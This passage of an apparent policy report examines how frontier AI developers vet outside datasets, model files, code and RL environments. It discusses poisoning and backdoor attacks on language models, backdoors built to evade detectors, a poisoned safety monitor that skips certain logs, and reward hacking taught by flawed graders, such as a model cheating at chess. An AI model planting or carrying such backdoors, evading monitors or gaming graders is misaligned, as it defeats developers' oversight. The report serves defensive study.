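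The data are also probably less clean than they look. Feng and colleagues report that later researchers found subtle traces of the preference, which people and language models could often identify by reading the examples. In the United Kingdom dataset, one answer listed "bin liners" among the things people forget when planning a party, where an American would say "trash bags". A filter that judges one example at a time would keep most such answers, because the British wording only becomes meaningful across thousands of them.

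Reading the examples together may not tell a reviewer what is wrong either. In the comments on *Subliminal learning across models*, one of the post's writers described asking Claude whether three such datasets were poisoned, and with what. Claude identified the one favouring Stalin, but thought the one promoting New York was meant to cause hallucinations and the British one was meant to make a model worse at design. A reviewer might rightly reject all three on suspicion alone, but an honest dataset from a British supplier would have the same British style and might be rejected too.

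Draganov and colleagues found that the strength of their attack depended on the share of poisoned examples, whereas the backdoors in the 250-document study depended on the number of poisoned documents. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. A developer can therefore weaken this attack by buying data from several suppliers, which lowers the poisoned share, but that would do little against a backdoor that needs only a fixed number of documents.

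### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

A developer that imports a finished model may never see its training data, so it has to examine the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that this is hard because a backdoored model behaves normally almost all the time, and a useful scanner has to work even when the trigger and the bad behaviour are unknown. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that stays hidden from the user even when triggered, because the AI agent secretly calls a tool while giving the same answer as usual.

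Microsoft's scanner works because models memorize some of their training examples. It gets the model to reproduce fragments of them, looks for recurring strings, and tests whether any of these has an unusual effect on the model's output and internal attention. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model give a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It was less reliable when the response varied, as with backdoors that made models write insecure code, where it recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

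The scanner works only if the model reproduces something about the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which searches for prompts close to the trigger. For a model whose trigger was the word "deployment" between two symbols, the top results were phrases about deployment. None set off the backdoor, but an engineer who saw them would know to look for a trigger related to deployment.

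Other researchers look for backdoors in the weights without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) computes a statistic from the weights to rank every token in the model's vocabulary. In 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token came from the trigger. Both models were tiny by current standards. An attacker who knew about the test could also train a model to avoid it. In eight models trained this way, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, though it still ranked first in at least one part of each model.

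The table gives the main results for data and for weights.

| Check | Attack it faced | Share caught | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model filter (Draganov and colleagues) | Conventional backdoor with an odd inserted word | 100% of examples | Flagged 6% of the other examples |
| Fully informed language-model filter (Draganov and colleagues) | Phantom Transfer, four targets | 1.4% to 5.8% of examples | The attack still worked |
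| Microsoft's scanner | Backdoors with a fixed response | 36 of 41 models | Weaker when the response varies |
| Reading the weights (Khilar) | Ordinary backdoors in two small models | 14 of 14 backdoors | An informed attacker can disrupt the ranking |

As with pickle scanners, the good results come from attacks that the testers knew how to make. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, an earlier study, found that the success of existing detectors depended heavily on how the attacker planted the backdoor. Scanners can also raise false alarms, and one described in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) rated clean models as suspicious. The largest model in Microsoft's tests had 14 billion weights, so the results are weak evidence about frontier-sized models, although many of the outside models that developers import for filtering or monitoring are small.

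A reviewer may be better able to find hidden behaviour if she can monitor the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes probes that read a model's internal activity and detect when it is about to misbehave. In controlled tests, they distinguished these cases from normal behaviour almost perfectly, even without information about the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal features could be used to distinguish triggered prompts from ordinary ones in two models with known triggers. However, an attacker might train a backdoor to evade a known probe, and the company has to keep the probe running for as long as it uses the model.

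Most of these tools would not work well on the nonprofit's monitor. Its backdoor would stop it from flagging certain logs, but it doesn't flag most logs anyway, so there is no strange output to search for. If the monitor only gives each log a score, it also can't write out fragments of its training data. The developer might do better to use the nonprofit's method to train a new monitor from a base model it already trusts, which would leave only the nonprofit's dataset to worry about.

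### Why RL environments are hard to vet

An outside RL environment combines code, task data and a grader, and reviewers have to examine each differently. They can check the code as they would any package and run it on a sealed machine. They can read the tasks, or at least scan them for hidden instructions. The grader is harder to review because they have to work out what a model will learn from it.

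In ordinary fine-tuning, the reviewer can read the examples before training starts. In RL, the model generates its own examples during training and the grader's scores determine which ones training reinforces, so most of the text that will shape the model does not exist when the reviewer receives the environment.

Suppose a vendor sells an environment for fixing bugs in web applications, with a grader that runs tests on the model's code. For tasks that mention a certain payment company, the tests never check whether the code verifies the customer's password. Code that skips this verification passes just as often, so if the grader also rewards short solutions, training will favour leaving it out. The result is something like a backdoor, with the company's name as the trigger. Yet every task is reasonable, and every line of the grader does what it appears to do. The flaw is a missing test,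 and developers very often leave out tests by honest mistake.

A model that learned to cheat at chess by overwriting the board in one environment may later write training data on other subjects for a successor with the same base. The experiment in *Beyond Owls* suggests that the successor could pick up the habit of cheating from that data.

Reviewers can look for such flaws by running the environment with an existing model and reading the highest-scoring attempts. They can also write bad answers and see whether the grader accepts them. Both take time. At $1,000 a task, a $500,000 contract buys 500 tasks. If an engineer spends two hours trying to fool the grader on each task, the review takes about half a year. An AI system could make many more attempts, but a stronger model may still find a loophole during training that the reviewing model missed. Reviewers therefore have reason to keep reading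 high-scoring attempts after training starts.

### Vetting the data or testing the model

Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on filtering data and should also audit the trained model, preferably with access to its internals. They don't suggest giving up on filters, which stop cruder attacks. They disagree with people who would put most of the effort into vetting data about which check to trust when a dataset looks clean.

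Finding a problem in a dataset before training costs less than finding it in the finished model. A developer that rejects a dataset before training loses what it paid for it. If an audit finds the problem afterwards, the developer may have to repeat the training run, and its managers will be under pressure to explain the finding away. Developers can also vet data while another model is training, whereas auditing a finished model delays its release.

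Model testing can reveal poisoning even if the tester doesn't understand how the poison works. Nobody has fully explained what carries the preference in Phantom Transfer, but asking the trained models about their favourite things was often enough to reveal it. An AI judge flagged as suspicious every evaluation of the models with a simple pro-Reagan bias, but also 30% of evaluations of a clean model. If one dataset in a hundred were poisoned, that rate would produce about 30 false alarms for each correct one. Petri, an automated auditing tool that questions a model at length, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one.

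The audits did much worse on models with a backdoor that made them favour Catholicism only when a prompt mentioned Reagan. To find this, an auditor would have to bring up Reagan and religion together, and has no reason to. Vetting the data has the same weakness, because a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for will miss a subtle pattern. Detection therefore depends heavily on how well a defender can guess the attacker's aim. A developer might reasonably test for favouritism towards governments and companies, or for insecure code, but it can't test every combination of subject and trigger.

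A trial run could combine the two approaches. The developer would fine-tune one spare model on the suspect dataset and another on the same requests with answers from a trusted model, then compare the two. Feng and colleagues found that LoRA picks up hidden preferences in Phantom Transfer data more strongly than full training does, so a trial using LoRA, which takes less compute, might exaggerate the problem and make it easier to see. The spare models should not be too small, because larger models were more susceptible in Draganov and colleagues' tests. Applying these results to a trial run is an inference, and the comparison could still miss a well-hidden backdoor.

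Trials suit a dataset that arrives from one supplier as a single delivery. They would not help much with 250 documents scattered through a web crawl, because nobody knows which part to test and a trial of the whole crawl would cost as much as training the model.

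## What developers' and governments' written rules require

Frontier AI developers and governments have published many rules, but few mention outside code, data or model files. Most cover what a finished model could help people do, or how to protect its weights from theft. Where a rule does cover outside material, its strength in an AI takeoff depends on who may approve the material, who may grant exceptions, and whether anyone outside the company checks compliance.

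### Anthropic's policy and security standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains both Anthropic's own plans and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. The policy mentions outside software only once, in an industry recommendation for central control over third-party applications and software updates as a precaution against opportunistic theft of model weights. It has no rule for outside datasets or model files.

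*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, an earlier text, is more specific. It is Anthropic's report on adopting the third of its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), the tiers into which it groups its protections, in May 2025. It reprints the security standard Anthropic had to meet, which was meant to keep compromised components out of the systems on which Anthropic develops models and to let in only trusted code and hardware. Anthropic expected this to require a software inventory, integrity checks and a list of approved programs, among other measures. The report lists supply-chain attacks, such as the compromise of a software library, as one of six main kinds of attack. It also describes scanning dependencies, verifying packages and checking signatures in the build system.

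Anthropic's standard addresses theft of model weights, so it does not cover poisoned datasets. It also excludes attacks by state hackers who target Anthropic specifically, and by about ten other groups with similar resources. The attacker who spent two years becoming a maintainer of xz, an open-source compression tool, may well belong to one of those categories.

Since version 3.0 (February 2026), Anthropic's policy has not listed the controls future models will need. Anthropic found such lists "overly rigid" and now asks developers to make a strong argument that their protections are good enough. It promises to keep the ASL-3 protections or use something at least as robust, so it can replace a package scanner with a better one without amending the policy. That is sensible when attackers change their methods every few months. But Anthropic could also drop a check it considered unnecessary,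 and outsiders could not point to a written rule that required it.

The approvals that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires are for decisions about models. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, must approve. The officer also reviews major contracts. Anthropic's example is a deployment partnership, but a seven-figure purchase of reinforcement learning environments might count too.

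The closest thing the policy has to an exception procedure is a duty to report. Once a Risk Report describes a protection, Anthropic must either keep to it or track and report "noteworthy changes and deviations", usually in a later report. Readers should eventually find out if the company switched off package scanning for a month. But Anthropic decides what is noteworthy, so they would probably never hear about a waiver for the nonprofit's monitor.

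About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but does not judge whether the results were good.

### OpenAI's and Google's rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. Its list of security measures includes encrypting weights, requiring several people to approve access to them, screening staff, and using sealed environments with restricted outbound traffic. The list does not mention outside code, datasets or model files. The framework describes protecting training data from theft and intrusion, but does not discuss whether the data could itself carry an attack.

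OpenAI calls the list "non-exhaustive", and the company does more than the list suggests, since it was already introducing age limits for new packages when the TanStack malware arrived. The framework is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI does, though better evidence of what it has promised. A company in a hurry can drop a check it never published without breaking a promise.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an accounting firm tests whether the controls a company has described worked over a period of months, and certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. If those controls include review of outside packages, an auditor may well have tested it, but neither company's framework shows whether they do.

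OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. An outside analysis of the April 2025 revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, explains that a model with "High" capability in biology or chemistry triggers security controls. For the more dangerous "Critical" level, OpenAI had not yet specified its response.

Google has written in more detail about outside artifacts. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat datasets as a new class of dependency that developers should track as they track code. Besides signed provenance, they describe the software bill of materials, a list of an artifact's components. Google combines a system that checks software before it runs on the company's clusters, a public framework called SLSA for securing the path from source code to finished package, and a set of signing tools called Sigstore.

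Such records are useful even when a review misses something. If researchers discover a backdoor in a popular dataset, a developer with complete records can look up which models trained on it, and which later models learned from those, rather than having to rely on its engineers' memories.

Getting outsiders to supply the records is difficult. Few people sign the models they put on Hugging Face, probably because managing cryptographic keys is laborious and signing slows uploads. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that security measures fail if developers cannot or will not use them. A strict rule against unsigned models would therefore keep out many harmless ones, and staff would soon ask for exceptions.

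### The most demanding package rule

RAND's SL5 has the strictest written rule for outside software, and developers have been reluctant to promise anything close to it. For AI that could automate research, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach security roughly in line with SL4, but does not commit to reaching it alone. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also uses RAND's levels to recommend how well a developer should protect models with particular dangerous capabilities.

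Among the rules discussed here that a developer wrote for itself, the most demanding is in a plan that Anthropic published in October 2024 and that Anthropic (2026) still keeps on its policy page. The plan works roughly like this:

1. An automated scan builds an inventory of all the software that Anthropic uses to develop and deploy models.
2. A scanner examines every incoming package, and staff can download only those it considers secure.
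3. Each package must come with provenance metadata.
4. Staff follow a strict approval process before they install software on their own machines, which refuse to run anything unapproved.
5. Anthropic keeps scanning the packages it has accepted and watches for newly announced flaws.

The nonprofit could probably satisfy this for its own library by moving its releases to a build service that writes provenance records. The dependencies are a bigger problem. If one of them is an old package whose maintainer has never published such a record, a strict reading of the plan would exclude the whole monitor. Anthropic does not explain what happens in that case, and an engineer would ask for a waiver.

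The plan also has gaps. It covers packages and programs, so the nonprofit's model file and test dataset could arrive without meeting any of these requirements. Requiring provenance metadata would not have stopped the malicious TanStack packages, which had valid records. A list of approved programs gives limited protection, because an approved copy of Python can usually run an unapproved script.

Anthropic described the plan as non-binding. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic confirmed that it scans dependencies and verifies packages, but did not mention a rule that every incoming package must have provenance. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic adopted that rule, weakened it or dropped it.

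### What governments ask for

NIST, the American standards agency, covers outside code, data and models more fully than the companies' frameworks do. Its general guide to secure programming is the Secure Software Development Framework, which Anthropic called the gold standard, along with SLSA, in a 2023 post on securing frontier models. In July 2024, NIST added a supplement for AI, SP 800-218A. It advises developers to check data for signs of poisoning and tampering before training on it, and to track where the data came from when they can. It also advises them to verify the integrity, provenance and security of any model they acquire, and to scan and test it before use. Both the guide and the supplement are voluntary, and each organization decides how to apply them.

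The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Developers who sign the code state which attackers they intend to withstand and adopt a set of security measures, including checking training data for signs of tampering. They may substitute other measures that achieve the same objective. The code is much less specific about software packages and imported model files. OpenAI says that if it finds it has not adhered to the code, it will create and carry out a plan to correct this.

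California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine a company that does not follow its own. OpenAI published its governance framework to meet this requirement. The framework contains no specific promise about outside packages, so the state has little to enforce there.

| Text | Outside artifacts it names | Who approves | Exceptions | Outside check |
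|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Software, once, in advice to the industry | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, for Risk Reports | Anthropic reports noteworthy deviations | Yearly review of procedures |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard | Software components | Not stated | Not stated | Independent validation and testing |
| Anthropic's plan of October 2024 | Packages and locally installed software | Not stated | Not stated | Outside experts simulate attacks |
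| OpenAI's governance framework | None | Not stated for artifacts | Not stated | SOC 2 audits and ISO certification |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Code, data and models | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | None |
| EU code of practice | Mainly training data | Left to the developer | Substitutes that meet the same objective | European Commission |

The most detailed rules are therefore the least binding. NIST's guidance would cover every part of the nonprofit's monitor, but developers don't have to follow it. A regulator enforces the European code, but the code lets developers decide how closely to inspect a package.

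### What happens when a rival is less careful

Developers have also written down when they would relax their own requirements. These clauses concern whole models, and none mentions review of outside artifacts. They still matter to review because a company that may continue before its security is adequate is more likely to run short of time to check what it imports than one that must stop.

Anthropic's older policy had a firm rule. As Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain, it defined levels of capability and the protections each would require, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not provide them. The rewrite of February 2026 replaced that with commitments that depend on competitors. In version 3.4, two of these can oblige Anthropic to delay:

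- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

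"Highly capable" is a high threshold, met when Anthropic's models could replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or when AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of progress. The commitments therefore apply at about the point where an AI takeoff begins.

If two companies reach that point within weeks of each other and one has weak protections, neither commitment requires the more careful company to delay. The first does not apply because that company has no significant lead, and the second does not apply because one of its competitors is unsafe. Reviewers would be under the most pressure in this situation. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing even where it has not promised to.

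Anthropic made the change because it sees a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stopped to improve its protections while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic accepts that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Greenblatt expected even cautious companies to reason this way.

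Critics object partly to the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that many people relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. He adds that if Anthropic had always meant its commitment to depend on its rivals, the old policy could have said so. He describes flexibility as the fundamental design principle of the new policy.

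If Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies already create, the new policy requires approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as well as the chief executive. The Trust helps choose the board.

OpenAI kept its requirements in place, but when it announced its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, it wrote that it might relax them if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

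Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, replied that "the race to the bottom is speeding up" (Fortune, 2025). The condition about staying ahead of the rival supports his point, because it allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards almost to the level of a careless competitor's, but OpenAI would have to announce that it was using the clause. Anthropic could go ahead in a close race without using such a clause, though its Risk Report would have to justify the decision.

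Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its framework, writing that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A company could therefore weaken its rules because another company has none. Of the rules discussed here, only the law applies to a developer regardless of what its rivals do.

### Goals that can move

Anthropic now puts its plans for better security in a separate document, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. It describes them as public goals that it will grade itself against, not hard commitments. In the 19 October 2026 version, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. The public version does not give the full list because Anthropic removes details that could help attackers, but all full-time employees can read the complete text.

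The roadmap records what happened to earlier goals. Anthropic moved the deadline for one security project from May to September 2026 to free the same people for more urgent improvements. The project involved prototyping its main workflows under extreme security, partly to measure how much that would reduce productivity. In October, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the substance of the goal. Explaining a missed date publicly is better than leaving it unrecorded, but readers have to take Anthropic's word about the result.

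Anthropic also stopped routinely checking a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards against the principles it wants Claude to follow. The check had found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and a later repeat on another sample again found nothing. Stopping looks reasonable, since the check duplicated others and was not mainly a search for sabotage. But a clean sample is weak evidence that the data contains no well-hidden poisoned examples, and a company under pressure could use the same reasoning to drop a check that does matter.

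### Waivers and outside audits

The published frameworks do not specify who at Anthropic or OpenAI may approve a particular package, dataset or model file, who may let one in without the usual checks, or how many such waivers have been granted. Anthropic's ASL-3 report mentions "exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls, which the company wanted to reduce and resolve more quickly. Exceptions therefore existed in 2025, but the report does not give their number or break them down by type. Outsiders cannot tell from these documents whether waivers become more common as a release date approaches.

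Some of this secrecy is justified, because an attacker would benefit from knowing which packages skip a scan. But a company could publish a monthly total without naming the packages, or show the details to an auditor.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits deep enough to answer these questions. Auditors would see governance records, interview staff and compare a company's security practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best audits today, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach the second-lowest soon.

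An auditor would not need to read every approval to find out whether reviewers were skipping their work. If a fraction *q* of reviews were improper and the auditor examined *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

An auditor who checks 60 approvals has about a 95% chance of finding a problem if one review in twenty was improper, and about a 45% chance if it was one in a hundred. This assumes that the auditor can recognize a bad review. A signed waiver is easy to recognize, but to spot a lapse the auditor would also need timestamps showing how long each review took.

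Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend automatic monitoring between audits. The problem would be worse in a takeoff. Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment within 30 days. At the pace Chan and colleagues think full automation might eventually allow, AI would advance about as much in those 30 days as it now does in ten months.

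Anthropic must obtain such a review only when a Risk Report covers highly capable models and omits information that a safety researcher would need, or when the trust requests one. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. They would assess Anthropic's overall reasoning about risk and might not look at a list of approved packages.

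Evaluators who work inside the company could follow events more closely. Anthropic has committed to hosting some, and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support them, including what the evaluators should be able to see. If their access includes the approval records for outside artifacts, they could count waivers during a training run.

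## How long review delays outside safety tools, and whether AI reviewers would shorten it

The nonprofit's monitor needs so many approvals because it arrives as a library, a model file and a dataset. If the nonprofit sent a ten-page description of how to build one instead, the security reviewers would have no outside code, model or data to inspect. The delay therefore depends partly on the form outside safety work takes.

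### Five ways to hand over safety work

| Form | What the developer checks | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Written method | Its own engineers' code, as for any internal change | Details that the authors never wrote down |
| Source code | Maintainers, dependencies, what the code does and what it can reach | Later fixes, if the developer keeps its own copy |
| Dataset | Origin, legal rights, poisoned examples and hidden instructions | The reasons behind the labels |
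| Model file | File format, who trained it, possible backdoors | The training data, and with it the ability to retrain |
| Hosted service | The supplier's security, and what data would leave the company | Use on sealed machines, and access to the model's internals |

A written method is the easiest to bring in because the developer's own engineers write the code. An attacker could publish a method with a deliberate weakness, such as a filter that ignores a certain kind of text, but anyone who read the paper might notice. Missing detail is probably a more common problem. If the paper leaves out a monitor's alert threshold or the versions that failed, the developer's engineers have to work these out again. Conversation can fill such gaps. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how its specialists work with Anthropic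 and OpenAI to find vulnerabilities and strengthen safeguards. These specialists can explain a finding without anyone having to scan a package.

Reviewers can see how a tool works from its source code, and outsiders may already have read it. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) says that independent researchers and institutions can review Inspect, AISI's toolkit for testing models, because its code is open. But a developer would still need to know who had read which version, and how carefully.

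A test dataset loses much of its value if it leaks into a model's training data, because the model may then pass the test from memory. The nonprofit would have to trust the developer to keep its logs out of training data.

With a hosted service, the developer imports nothing but has to send data out. For the monitor, that data would be the agents' logs, and few security teams would agree to send those to a four-person organization. Hosting works better for evaluations, where the outsider only has to send questions to the model, though outsiders can still run short of time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release, and that they often share a single, capped connection. Those limits concern access to models, so they don't show how long a developer takes to review a tool.

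### What the adoption of Inspect shows about timing

AISI released Inspect as open source in May 2024. Researchers use it to set up tests, run models through them in a sealed environment, and score and record the results. A companion project offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

Apollo Research, the evaluation organization that Hobbhahn runs, tried Inspect for three months and then dropped its own framework. AISI quotes Apollo as saying that Inspect had features Apollo would have needed months to build. METR, which also evaluates frontier models, has built its evaluation platform on Inspect, and other governments have adopted Inspect. Other tools can run on top of it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used the auditing tool Petri on Inspect, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge. A company that wanted to copy that set-up would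 have to review two outside tools.

None of the adopters AISI names trains frontier models, and Apollo spent its three months trialling the whole tool rather than doing a security review. A frontier developer might be quicker because it has more staff, though having more to protect could also slow it down. A large training run can start and finish in about three months, so that would be a long wait for a frontier developer.

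Code review at a mid-sized software company gives a rough sense of the delay. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, measured the time from an engineer's first saved work to the final decision, for changes that got a written comment from a human reviewer. Nine in ten of these changes were originally finished within about 63 hours. As AI use grew, the time needed to finish nine in ten peaked near 114 hours, and it was still around 73 hours in 2026. A stranger's model file would probably take longer, since these changes came from colleagues.

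Reading a package's code can be very fast. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three security experts check 7,787 JavaScript packages that others had labelled malicious. The experts spent about 287 hours combined, or a little over two minutes per package. Scanners had already marked the suspicious lines, help that a reviewer of an apparently harmless package would not have. The experts rejected the label for 1,367 packages, so even published collections of malware contain many mistakes.

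### Ten reviews a week

If reading takes minutes or hours and approval takes weeks, a request must spend most of its time waiting. A standard model of a queue shows how quickly the wait can grow. Suppose that a review team clears an average of μ items a week, and that λ items arrive. If arrivals and review times both vary at random, and the team takes items in order, the average time from arrival to approval is

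1/(μ − λ) weeks.

For a team that clears ten items a week:

| Arrivals per week | Average time to approval | Average number of items waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Half a week | 4 |
| 9 | One week | 9 |
| 9.5 | Two weeks | 19 |
| More than 10 | Keeps rising | Keeps rising |

A 19% rise in arrivals, from 8 to 9.5 a week, quadruples the delay. If arrivals then climb to 16 a week and reviewers still clear 10, the backlog grows by six items every week. After ten weeks it has grown by 60 items, so each new request waits at least six weeks. The model does not account for real reviewers, who by then would work late, skim or ask for permission to skip some checks.

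The average also hides who waits. Suppose that 8.5 of the 9.5 weekly arrivals are things that make models more capable, and that one is a safety tool. The order in which the team takes them makes an enormous difference:

| Which items the team takes first | Average time for a capability item | Average time for a safety tool |
|---|---|---|
| Capability items | 0.7 weeks | 12.8 weeks |
| Whichever arrived first | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
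| Safety tools | 2.2 weeks | 0.2 weeks |

The overall average wait is two weeks in every row. A company that always reviewed capability items first could truthfully report that average while its safety tools waited three months. Because there are few safety tools, reviewing them first would delay capability items by only about a day and a half compared with taking everything in order, though the head of a training run who was used to five-day approvals would still object.

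### A six-week review at ten times the speed

If research ran ten times as fast as it does today, close to Chan and colleagues' estimate for full automation, as much research would get done during a six-week review as now gets done in 60 weeks.

When review delays an RL environment, the people waiting to train on it will complain. But training usually goes ahead without a delayed monitor, so the developer makes 60 weeks' worth of progress unmonitored and nobody misses a deadline. The people harmed by the delay may not know that the tool exists.

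Safety tools can also go out of date while they wait. Suppose that a monitor works for *L* weeks' worth of progress at today's pace before models change too much for it. If research runs *s* times as fast and the review takes *d* weeks, the developer gets

*L*/*s* − *d*

weeks of use from it. A monitor that would last a year at today's pace gives 46 weeks of use after a six-week review. At ten times the pace, it lasts just over five weeks and is obsolete before the reviewers approve it. To get even half of its useful life, the developer would have to finish the review in about two and a half weeks. A written method probably lasts longer, since engineers can apply it again to each new model.

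### More code, fewer human comments

Hobbhahn would have AI systems do more of the reviewing. AI systems also produce more for people to review, and a study by He and colleagues followed a company where AI did more of the reviewing and also added to what people had to review. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they each merged per month. The researchers had records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

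The engineers met the target after ten months. The total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on about 39% of changes before and 21% afterwards. Because there were so many more changes, the number they commented on still grew by roughly two-thirds, which was faster than the number of reviewers grew.

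He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by bypassing human reviewers. Late in the study, it deliberately began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review. The typical reviewer also approved about twice as many changes without writing anything, which looks more like a lapse, though nobody can tell from the records how closely those reviewers read the code.

Engineers did not later have to undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But engineers undo a change only after they notice a problem, so this measure would not reveal a well-hidden backdoor. The company also gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper limit on what most companies could expect.

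AI-written code does not seem easier for people to review. At this company, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merging, after allowing for their size. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. He and colleagues, however, found no such increase. Open-source projects may be less careful. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes written by a person with AI help were closed without an explicit review. Among these changes, those from contributors with little responsibility for the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, which could help an attacker trying to poison a package.

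### How well AI reviewers find bugs

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past code changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The AI reviewer received the change, its description and the rest of the project's code, but no hint that there was a bug. It passed if its five most important findings included the known bug.

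The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier. Opus 5 took about ten minutes and $3 per change. The test was designed so that human reviewers had caught about half the bugs before the code went in. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs they had missed, so it would have added a lot even to a careful human review. Together, the reviewers and Opus 5 caught 82.1%.

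These flaws were honest mistakes, but an attacker can choose where to plant one, and several of the AI reviewers' weaknesses would help him. The reviewers did worse on large changes, on changes that claimed to fix a bug, and on flaws they could recognize only by looking beyond the changed lines. In some cases they believed a misleading description or comment, which an attacker could write deliberately. They also rarely ran the code. On 800 further changes from two large private codebases, detection fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the whole project. A frontier developer's training code may be more like those private codebases than a popular open-source library.

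People still have to read what the AI reviewer reports. Opus 5 listed about six findings per change, and the test did not measure how many of the others were worth reading. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more of the minor problems but not more of the serious ones, and did not save them time.

### How well they find malicious packages

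Guo and colleagues tested detectors on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 popular, harmless JavaScript packages, which is closer to the problem a reviewer faces. Two of the detectors, SocketAI and IntelGuard, use a language model to judge whether a package is malicious. The table compares them with two conventional scanners.

| Tool | How it judges a package | Malicious packages missed | Harmless packages flagged |
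|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | Flags code that could do something sensitive | 1.3% | 85.5% |
| GuardDog | Follows data from sensitive sources to the network, among other rules | 10.1% | 2.5% |
| SocketAI | A language model reads the code and then challenges its own suspicions | 55.6% | 0.7% |
| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with known malware | 6.2% | 1.5% |

SocketAI and IntelGuard used the same small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI missed more than half of the malware, partly because its instructions had the model question its own findings, which often led it to reject correct ones. SocketAI also read only 20 files per package. IntelGuard gave the model similar examples from a collection based on more than 8,000 reports of earlier attacks. A developer therefore needs to test the whole reviewing system, because the model alone is a poor guide to how much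 malware the system will catch.

GPT-4.1 mini is well behind the best current models, so a newer model might do considerably better. But the test was fairly easy, since about 80% of the malicious packages made no attempt to hide what they did, and IntelGuard's method suits attacks that resemble earlier ones. It detected 98.5% of the packages that sent stolen data out, but only 62.5% of those that inserted malicious content into web pages. Such tools usually catch attacks like the one on LiteLLM in March, which collected credentials and sent them out, but the backdoor in xz was much better hidden.

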